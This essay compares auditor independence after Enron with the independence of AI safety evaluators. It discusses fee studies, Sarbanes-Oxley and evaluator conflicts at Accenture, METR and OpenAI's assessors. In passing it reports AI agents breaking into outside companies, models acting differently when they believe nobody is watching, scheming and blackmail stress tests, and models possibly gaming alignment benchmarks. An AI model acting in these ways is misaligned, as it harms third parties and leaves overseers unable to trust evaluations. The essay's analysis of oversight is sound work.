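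Shredding Enron documents destroyed Andersen more directly than its audits of Enron did. Federal prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, clients left within weeks, and a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August it had given up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had not made clear to the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, was gone, and large companies had four big audit firms to choose from instead of five.

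### What the consulting fees explain

The $27 million is less clear evidence than it looks. Some of it paid for tax work and tasks auditors normally do, and Berardino put consulting and similar services at about $13 million. He admitted an error of judgement over one of the smaller entities but said Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. If so, even a completely independent auditor might have missed the collateral, though the $51 million should have been easier to handle.

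Enron's fees were about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from Enron's departure. The fees mattered much more to the Houston office and to David Duncan, the lead partner on the Enron audit. But one partner's dependence on the client is harder to blame after the February 2001 meeting, where colleagues with less at stake considered the same risks and also chose to keep Enron as a client.

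If Andersen had sold Enron no other services, Enron would still have paid it $25 million a year for the audit. By the earlier calculation, reducing the chance of losing Enron by 30 percentage points was worth $15.6 million a year to Andersen with the other fees, and would have been worth $7.5 million without them.

Andersen's audits of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management give better evidence that a client used other work to influence its auditor. The SEC found that the company had capped Andersen's fees for the corporate audit but told the firm it could earn more from "special work". From 1991 to 1997 Andersen billed Waste Management's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services. In 2001 Andersen paid a $7 million penalty over those audits.

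Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, found that Andersen's large clients had not restated their accounts significantly more often than the other big firms' clients, which weakens the case that Andersen was unusually corrupt. All the big firms sold consulting to audit clients, so the result could mean either that the whole industry shared a problem or that the practice did little harm in most audits.

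### Four studies of non-audit fees

Starting in February 2001, the SEC required listed companies to publish what they paid their auditors, and researchers immediately began comparing those fees with signs of bad accounting.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used the first 3,074 of these disclosures to study accruals, the accounting entries that make profit differ from cash flow, such as an estimate of how many customers will pay their bills. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from its sales and equipment, and treat the rest as a sign that managers may have adjusted the profit. Companies that bought relatively more other services from their auditors had larger unexplained accruals and more often just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Share prices also fell slightly when companies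 disclosed high non-audit fees.

The weakness is that a fast-growing company may have unusual accruals and also need a lot of consulting, even if its auditor is strict. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the study and controlled for each company's financial performance. They found that non-audit fees were then associated with unexplained accruals only where these lowered reported profit, which a company seeking leniency from its auditor would be unlikely to want. They also objected to measuring an auditor's dependence on a client by the proportion of fees that comes from other services. A company that pays $100,000 for its audit and $100,000 for advice has the same proportion as one that pays $25 million for each, but the auditor is likely to worry only about losing the second.

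In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied more than a thousand companies in financial distress to see which auditors added a "going-concern" warning that the client might not survive the next year. Clients strongly dislike these warnings, and the decision belongs to the auditor, so this is a more direct test of independence than accruals. Auditors with high non-audit fees were no less likely to give a warning. But a failing company has little future business to offer, and its investors are likely to sue an auditor who gave no warning, so auditors may be strict in such cases and still be lenient with prosperous clients.

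In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz used confidential fee data from audit firms to compare companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. Fees for financial system design and internal audit, which Congress had since barred auditors from selling to audit clients, had no significant link to restatements. Companies that paid their auditors more for unspecified services restated somewhat more often, while those that bought more tax services from them restated less often. The tax result supports the firms' claim that other services give auditors useful knowledge, but restatements include only errors that somebody found and admitted.

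| Study | Sign of a poor audit | Relation to non-audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| Frankel and colleagues, 2002 | Unexplained accruals, narrowly met forecasts | More signs with higher fees |
| Ashbaugh and colleagues, 2003 | The same, adjusted for performance | No systematic relation |
| DeFond and colleagues, 2002 | Missing going-concern warnings | None |
| Kinney and colleagues, 2004 | Restatements | None for two banned services, worse for unspecified ones, better for tax |

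DeFond and Zhang's *A Review of Archival Auditing Research* (2014) concluded that the literature mostly fails to show that other services damage audits, although investors sometimes act as if they do. However, Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) argued in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* that auditors compromise their audits to win future work, which the current year's fees do not measure, and found signs of this before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021) reported in *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality* that selling other services can distract an audit office from its audits.

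I would not read the null results as proof that Enron-style fees are safe. If selling other services ruined one audit in 200, a sample of 3,000 companies would contain 15 ruined audits. An average over the whole sample could easily miss them, even if one of them was another Enron. The balance of the evidence is against a large effect in the typical audit, but we can learn much less from it about rare, expensive failures. The better case for a ban is that it guards against those failures and protects investors' trust.

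### The American ban and the European cap

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, before most of this research existed. Section 201 forbids an auditor to provide eight kinds of service to a listed company that it audits:

- bookkeeping
- design and installation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- internal audit
- management and human resources functions
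- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB, the audit regulator that the act created, may add other services to the list. Tax work and anything else not on the list remain legal if the directors on the company's audit committee approve them in advance. The SEC had already explained that such lists rest on the principles that auditors should not audit their own work, act as the client's managers or argue the client's case. These principles mostly address the risk of auditors checking their own work, and section 201 sets no limit on total fees.

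The European Union both banned some services and capped fees for the rest. Its 2014 regulation, which took effect in June 2016, has a longer blacklist that covers much tax work, though member states may allow some exceptions. It also caps fees for permitted non-audit services at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron's audit fee had been $25 million in each of those years, the cap would have been $17.5 million, and Andersen's total income from Enron would have fallen from $52 million to $42.5 million.

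Neither limit would clearly have barred the $5.7 million of advice Enron received on LJM and Chewco. The amount would have been well under the European cap, and section 201 might have allowed the work because auditors routinely advise clients on how to account for a transaction. Europe's blacklist might have barred some of it, since it covers services linked to a client's financing.

Within a few years of 2002, non-audit work fell from about half of what listed American companies paid their auditors to roughly a quarter. It is harder to say whether audits improved as a result. Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) found signs of better financial reporting since the act, but could not attribute them to any one provision because so much else changed at the same time. The ban is also hard to police. In 2019 PwC paid more than $7.9 million to settle SEC charges that it had, among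 other things, helped design and install financial reporting software for an audit client.

In Britain, the big firms' income from non-audit work for audit clients fell after the European rules took effect, and in 2018 KPMG said it would stop most such work for the largest listed companies it audited. I know of no good evidence that the European cap on fees for this work made audits more accurate.

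The drawbacks are clearer. Companies lose whatever their auditor would have learned from the other work, and Kinney and colleagues' tax result suggests that this knowledge is sometimes valuable. A large company may also have fewer auditors to choose from. If it uses two of the Big Four for systems and internal audit work, only the other two can become its auditor unless it first ends a contract.

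### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning that Accenture's staff would work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees. Accenture was Andersen's consulting arm until it broke away in 2000, and it took its present name in January 2001. It therefore has close experience of what happens when an auditor and a consultant share clients.

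Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will do the evaluation. Faculty will red-team the models (try to make them misbehave), assess whether they follow their intended goals, and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. This figure is not Accenture's fee.

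Anthropic first justifies choosing Accenture by the firm's experience of how businesses use AI in practice, which small research groups mostly lack. Anthropic prefers pooled or government money, but it justified paying Accenture directly by the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The arrangement is non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will add other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

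The urgency argument is reasonable up to a point, since no pooled fund existed and waiting for one would have meant less scrutiny in the meantime. But a five-year, $2 billion plan is long for a stopgap, and once two companies have built a business on direct payment, they have less reason to want a replacement.

The fee worries me less than the business Accenture and Anthropic already had together. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the use of its programming tool by Accenture's developers "our largest ever deployment" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The two companies also sell a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, under Accenture's name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, discusses these ties alongside Anthropic's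 admission that direct payment was not how evaluation should work in the long run.

Accenture stands to lose income from Anthropic, as Andersen did from Enron, and it also has a product to protect because it sells its own clients services that depend on Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous or unreliable, Accenture's salespeople would have to explain the finding to their customers.

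Section 201 does not cover that situation, but another audit rule does. The SEC forbids auditors to have a direct business relationship with an audit client, except as an ordinary customer buying its products. By that standard, Accenture could not be Anthropic's auditor. Ernst & Young broke the rule while auditing the software company PeopleSoft, because its consultants earned hundreds of millions of dollars by installing PeopleSoft's products for other companies. In 2004 an SEC judge barred the firm from taking new listed audit clients for six months, without finding that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong.

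Accenture's size partly reduces the concern about dependence. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) put Accenture's quarterly revenue at $18 billion. Even if Anthropic spent its entire $1 billion on fees to Accenture, at $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue. But Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was also below 1 per cent. Faculty's managers will also care far more about the contract than Accenture's shareholders do.

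Accenture has similar partnerships with Anthropic's rivals. Asianet Newsable's *Accenture Expands Federal AI Push With Google's Gemini Agents* describes a business group formed with Google in September 2026 and a May agreement with OpenAI on work for US federal agencies. These ties give Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over other developers, but they also give it a reason to avoid findings that would make businesses wary of AI in general.

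Anthropic's right to approve reports by evaluators new to it could make this conflict worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic had not yet settled how Accenture would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". If Anthropic applies the approval rule to Faculty, its paid evaluator and business partner will also need its permission to publish.

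### The open letter and its limits

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By October it had over 200 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

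1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, with full editorial control. At a minimum, developers should not own or govern them, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Developers should embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, subject only to limited, temporary redactions.
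4. Developers should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators should have funding they can count on even after publishing them.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the developer's own highly privileged employees.

The signatories' independence condition allows developers to pay evaluators, so Anthropic may pay Accenture as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The obstacle is the two companies' joint business group, as Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could reply that its business with Anthropic is not "significant" for a company of its size, and the signatories did not define the word. I think a partnership with 30,000 trained staff and a jointly sold product is clearly significant, but to be enforceable, the rule would need to define the word with a number or a list.

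Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objected that the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the letter, have close ties to the industry through shared donors and former staff. The independence condition explicitly restricts commercial business, but leaves ties of that kind to disclosure and mitigation. It would therefore keep out a consulting company such as Accenture more firmly than the signatories' own organisations, some of which could compete with Accenture for this work. This doesn't make the condition wrong, but both kinds of tie can bias a verdict, and the ban on other services covers only the commercial kind.

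A ban on selling other services would also not help where the evaluator earns nothing. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

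### Which services a ban would cover in AI

Applying the SEC's principles to AI evaluators gives a fairly clear answer for some services and a blurred one for others.

| Service to the developer | Main danger | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming as part of a published evaluation | Little, since this is the assessment itself | Allow |
| Private red-teaming, with the developer making the repairs | Dependence on repeat work | Allow, within a limit on fees |
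| Designing the safeguards or the repairs | Self-review | Ban |
| Building training environments | Self-review and spoiled tests | Ban |
| Writing the developer's safety case | Self-review, arguing the client's case | Ban |
| Selling the developer's products | A shared commercial interest | Ban |

Red-teaming is often testing, though it resembles consulting. An evaluator that finds a flaw, reports it and later checks whether the developer has fixed it is doing what auditors do when they report weak controls and check them again the next year. A conflict of interest arises if the evaluator also designs the fix, because it then judges its own work when it retests.

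Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives rewards for doing well. They raise a problem that financial audits do not have. If an evaluator builds environments that teach a model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions and then tests it on similar questions, a good score may show only that the model has learned that evaluator's style of question. Even an honest evaluator could therefore publish a misleading result.

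Safety advice is the hardest service to classify, since almost any useful finding implies some advice. Most people would want an evaluator to report that a developer's monitor misses messages in other languages, and that is a finding. Writing the safety case, the developer's own argument that a model is safe enough to use, goes beyond reporting findings. The accounting advice Enron received was also hard to classify, so I expect disputes about safety advice whichever services a regulator bans.

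Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is a current example. It is one of four assessors, along with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Goodfire as saying that it will use its platform to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment". Debugging and improving go beyond assessment, because they help the developer change the model. If Goodfire helps to remove a bad behaviour and later reports that the behaviour has gone, readers will be relying on its assessment of its own work.

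Apollo's task is closer to a pure assessment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, testing claims about matters such as whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. It will then publish two reports.

Goodfire also has a tie to a competitor, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A ban on selling other services to the assessed developer would not cover that investment.

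A strict ban would hurt small evaluators most. Many are already vulnerable to depending on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press has argued, and private testing, training environments and advice are the obvious services for them to sell. An audit firm with 1,000 audit clients can still sell consulting to thousands of other companies. But there are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so an evaluator that wants to assess all of them could not sell the banned services to any. If it earned $1 million from evaluations, $2 million from training environments and $1 million from grants, the ban would halve its income. The result would probably be fewer evaluators, or evaluators that depend more on evaluation fees.

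A less strict rule would ban evaluators from selling other services only to the developers they assess. An evaluator could build environments for one developer and assess another, as long as it did not assess the first for a few years afterwards. Earning money from the assessed company's competitor would still be a conflict of interest. I would accept that conflict and apply the ban to training environments and safety cases, where self-review can compromise the result, but allow private red-teaming until evaluators have another way to pay their staff.

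## How far AI evaluators resemble rating agencies and auditors

An evaluator that helped OpenAI repair a model and later vouched for the repair would stand roughly where Andersen stood with Enron's partnerships. Resemblances like this are easy to find but prove little by themselves, because the failures in finance needed several conditions at once. The argument that AI evaluators will fail in the same way has five premises:

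1. The evaluator depends on the developer it assesses.
2. A lenient verdict is hard to detect.
3. A favourable verdict is valuable enough for developers to want to buy it.
4. There is an agreed standard, which a lenient evaluator can bend.
5. The developer can replace an evaluator that is too strict.

An assessor gains more from leniency when it depends on the client's fees, when a favorable verdict is valuable to the client, and when the client might hire another assessor. It expects to lose less when leniency is hard to detect. Without a standard for the assessment, it is hard to say what an honest verdict would have been.

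### Dependence through access, careers and friendships

AI evaluators compare most favorably with rating agencies and auditors on funding. Issuers provide nearly all of the income from ratings and companies pay for their own audits, but METR and the government institutes take no fees from developers. Other commercial ties can still be worth more than any audit fee. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to a developer it assesses has a reason to please that developer, and a ban on consulting would not remove that reason.

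AI evaluators depend more on their clients for access than auditors and rating agencies do. If a client withholds its ledgers, the auditor has to say so in the audit opinion, and the SEC does not normally accept accounts with such an opinion. A rating agency can rate a bond from public information. Nobody outside a developer can test an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, separate control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a developer's free credits as only partly so, because the developer can withdraw them. By that measure, METR controls its budget but not its access to models. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled only the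 design never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to test without risking one's access. It still explains how an evaluator that accepts no fees can remain dependent on developers.

An evaluator that refused to depend on developers could not test unreleased models. Anthropic could veto METR's October review of its risk report, but the review still gave outsiders a second opinion on a document they could not fully check. Readers should give less weight to a review written on those terms, but it is usually more useful to them than no review, as long as the evaluator discloses the terms.

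Careers also tie evaluators to developers. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has written that it has to compete with frontier developers for staff. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so a researcher who offends two of them loses access to a large share of the best-paid jobs in the field.

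According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had "close personal relationships" with employees of AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

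Finance has firmer rules about such ties. An American auditor may not audit a company if his or her spouse sits on its board. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two partners who had become too close to people at their clients, one through a friendship and the other through a romance. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under accountants' rules. METR recently adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias", which leaves more to judgment than the audit rules do. An audit firm with thousands of partners can easily reassign an account, but METR has far fewer people to choose from.

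AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This explains the ties between evaluators and developers but doesn't make them harmless. However, evaluators' friends at developers often work on safety, and some may want a harsher report than their employer does. These friendships could therefore bias an evaluator in either direction, whereas a fee from the developer nearly always favours the developer.

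A nonprofit also has a mission to protect. METR's staff cannot take home profits from a lenient report, and if one were exposed, METR would lose the donors who support it because they expect candour. This adds to the losses that an auditor would weigh against the gains from leniency. But METR also needs access to unreleased models to pursue its mission, so concern for the mission can itself become a reason to soften a report. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar pressure when they said that fear of deterring future invitations had affected some of their drafting on the Hugging Face incident. Overall, AI evaluators depend less than rating agencies and auditors on fees from the companies they assess, but more on access and personal ties.

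### Donors with views about AI

Evaluators that refuse developers' money usually need donors, many of whom are worried about AI. If payment by issuers pushed ratings upward, payment by worried donors might lead evaluators to overstate risks. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a broader version of this charge in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, had reshaped the American debate. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China but only 39 per cent in the US thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll cannot show that grants caused this difference.

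By September 2026 METR itself faced criticism. *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian summary of a New York Post article, traces METR to a research centre run by Christiano, who once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, and to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with one's money and career. It presents METR's refusal of money from AI companies as suspicious in itself. METR's reply that it takes no funding from frontier developers addresses the accusation that Anthropic buys its verdicts, but not the accusation that donors shape them, since refusing developers' money leaves METR more reliant on donors.

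Sacks has interests of his own. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he left his White House post in May 2026 but still co-chairs the president's science council, and that he has invested in SpaceX, which now competes with Anthropic in AI. He told the network that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". His investments don't make his view of METR wrong, and the same goes for METR's findings and its donors.

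Other critics accuse the same donors of the opposite bias. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post by the writer Kevin Bass, which the site had not verified. Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds Anthropic shares that help fund the foundations behind METR, so METR's backers gain when Anthropic does well. Forbes has put the donated holding at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at May's $965 billion valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

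If both charges were true, the donors would want METR to frighten the public about AI and reassure it about Anthropic. METR's published findings do not fit either aim neatly. It judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models to be low, which alarmed donors would probably not have wanted. It also said that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, which shareholders would not have welcomed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly reports that METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. A few reports cannot rule out a modest bias, but they are evidence against a strong one in either direction.

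Bias towards alarm may be easier to find in how researchers design a test. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a dispute over tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developer does not want. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised such tests, and others in the field defended theirs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that his organisation's work was "getting lumped in" with weaker studies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said his company had clearly presented its study of blackmail by AI models as a stress test, not as a picture of normal use. The criticism came from a public institute with its own budget, and it covered work by a developer as well as by nonprofits.

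Evaluators can also state their own leanings. One team that tested claims about AI self-improvement told readers that its members had publicly doubted it was imminent. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) quotes the team as saying of such studies, "We do not think there is an 'unbiased' way to conduct them." Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, but investors still find their hostile research useful because they can check its claims against other evidence. Similarly, donors' influence on AI evaluators is less worrying when outsiders can rerun the tests.

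### How soon a lenient verdict comes to light

Inflated credit ratings became evident when borrowers stopped paying and tranches defaulted, because anyone could then compare the losses with the ratings. Bad audits came to light through restatements and bankruptcies. In both cases, this often happened years after the agency or auditor had been paid.

A wrong evaluation of a released AI model can come to light much faster. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot refuses to explain how to attack a computer network, any user can test that claim the same afternoon. Several laboratories can repeat a capability test within weeks, which no investor could do with a mortgage pool. Developers could train a model to do well on a known test, but evaluators can keep their questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with AVERI, the institute that works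 on audit standards, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

Users cannot repeat an evaluator's tests on an unreleased model, so an evaluator who judged one too leniently would have little to fear from them. A developer can use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, if it ever does, and a model released with strong safeguards may differ greatly from the version the developer's own engineers use. Under its November agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public.

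Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public learned of the summer's AI hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, campaigns for licensed private verifiers, so he has a stake in the conclusion. The facts in the article support their claim better for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own security team noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before anyone detected it, and Anthropic found out only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. The victim of a break-in might notice it, but if a model quietly did bad work on its developer's safety research, there might be nobody outside the company with a reason to look.

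Severe harms are also too rare to provide a record like that of bond defaults. Half a dozen frontier developers releasing a few major models a year will not produce a sample as large as Griffin and Tang's. Waiting for the data would also defeat the purpose of the evaluation if the harm is a catastrophe.

Unlike bonds, AI models can change their behaviour when someone is testing them. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that models have become so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. A good result might then reflect a lenient evaluator, a deceptive model or a safe one. Detection is therefore better than in finance for the visible abilities of released models, but worse for internal models and for behaviour that a model might hide.

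### What a favourable verdict is worth

Ratings were worth money because regulators wrote them into their rules. Under an American rule adopted in 2001, a bank with $100 million of ordinary home loans needed about $4 million of capital against them. For the same amount of mortgage securities, it needed $1.6 million if they were rated AAA or AA and $16 million if they were rated BB. These requirements applied whether or not the bank believed the rating, so an issuer could sell AAA securities even to a sceptical buyer. Audits are valuable because a company cannot keep its shares listed without one.

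AI evaluations carry much less legal weight than credit ratings or audits. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, NPR notes, and the pledge that companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. No regulator lets a bank or insurer hold less capital because METR found a model's risk low. A developer therefore gains less from a lenient verdict than an issuer did, which protects evaluators from some pressure. But a developer also loses little by avoiding evaluation, which is easier than corrupting an evaluator, so some models may not be evaluated.

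A good evaluation result has commercial value. Curi points out that some evaluation methods, such as tests of coding and mathematics, grew out of efforts to market new models. METR's time-horizon graph, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, also became a sales argument. According to *Measuring is not enough anymore*, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's figures and called the progress of AI agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on. The essay infers that the graph has probably brought more investment into AI, but it gives no direct evidence that investors changed their minds.

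An issuer always wants a higher credit rating, but an AI developer would like its evaluators to report both strong capabilities and low risk. An evaluator tempted to please the developer might therefore exaggerate the capabilities and play down the risk. A high score on METR's graph, for example, is a warning to people who fear powerful AI, but it also attracts people who want to invest in it.

The law is starting to give favorable evaluations another kind of value. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from January 2028 and to publish summaries, according to MINT Research's account of AI oversight. Freedman and Hadfield hope that independent verification will allow insurers to cover the risks of frontier AI. A good verdict could then lower a developer's premium. Anthropic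 has filed with the SEC to sell shares publicly, so investors may also come to rely on opinions about its models. The pressure on evaluators to give favorable verdicts is currently weaker than it was on rating agencies. If these plans go ahead, reforms meant to make evaluation more serious will increase that pressure.

### Who writes the standard

An auditor who wants to please a client has to misapply accounting rules that the client did not write. Companies do influence those rules. In 1994, after fierce lobbying, American standard-setters dropped a plan to make companies count stock options as an expense. But the weaker rule applied to every company, and investors could read it.

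AI developers mostly write their own thresholds and can change them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who points out that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to unilaterally slow or stop development if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a separate "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei replied at length, listing costly decisions that the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model. Whichever of them is right, an honest auditor checking compliance with a weaker policy would find fewer breaches.

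AI evaluators therefore mostly have no standard to bend, which makes their case worse than that of rating agencies and auditors. An evaluator does not need to misapply a rule if the developer has already loosened it. Vague rules also leave evaluators more room for the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described, because nearly any conclusion can seem reasonable. Cotra adds that developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model follows its developer's intentions, but that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

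OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 come somewhat closer to a proper audit. Apollo Research will examine four specific claims about OpenAI's models, including that they "have not attempted subversion during internal use", meaning covert attempts to undermine their developer. Like the claims in a company's accounts, these can be checked by someone other than the company, and a single clear example would disprove the claim about subversion. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Auditors similarly get a signed letter from a company's managers confirming what they have told the auditor.

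Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Such a check would be the closest equivalent to auditing accounts against the rules, and evaluators could do it without first settling the science of dangerous AI. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) relays a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. A common standard written by the three companies would make their results easier to compare, but it could be too low.

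### Replacing a strict evaluator, or doing without one

In structured finance, issuers could effectively threaten to replace a rating agency because the agencies were close substitutes. AI evaluators are harder to replace, for the same reasons that developers find it harder to shop among them, and an AI company that dropped METR would also attract attention from journalists and its own staff.

Unlike an issuer, which needed at least one rating, a developer does not need any evaluator. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The company also decides whether to release a model. Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, accepts that OpenAI's updated safeguards for that model may be robust, but complains that the public is at the mercy of companies that judge their own work and make the final decision on releases.

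Developers can also keep an evaluator and narrow its task. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's alignment assessment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed, though METR will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce gets six weeks for its assessment. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argue that such terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They are in a dispute with the company, but the published scopes show that OpenAI has limited what each assessor will examine.

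OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI and METR have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment. OpenAI will therefore be negotiating follow-up work around the time it receives the first results. This puts the evaluators in a similar position to auditors who offered a cheap first audit in the hope of profitable later work.

It is unclear whether the AI case is better on this point. AI evaluators have fewer rivals than rating agencies did, but weaker protection against a developer that prefers a smaller evaluation or none. Illinois's audit requirement should change both conditions. Developers will have to hire an auditor, but new firms will enter the market to meet the demand, which will make a strict auditor easier to replace.

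### False assurance from an independent test

Even an evaluation free of conflicts of interest may tell readers little. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the most that a single result can change a reasonable person's belief, given the number of tests. She concludes that a benchmark of modest size can rule out fairly common failures, but not rare ones.

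Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 questions and gets no harmful answers. If, to simplify, the model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^1,000. A perfectly safe model would always produce it. The clean result should therefore multiply the odds that the model is perfectly safe, rather than harmful at rate *p*, by 1/(1 − *p*)^1,000.

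| Harmful answers | Chance of 1,000 clean tests | Factor in favour of safety | Harmful answers in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 23,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1.001 | 10 |

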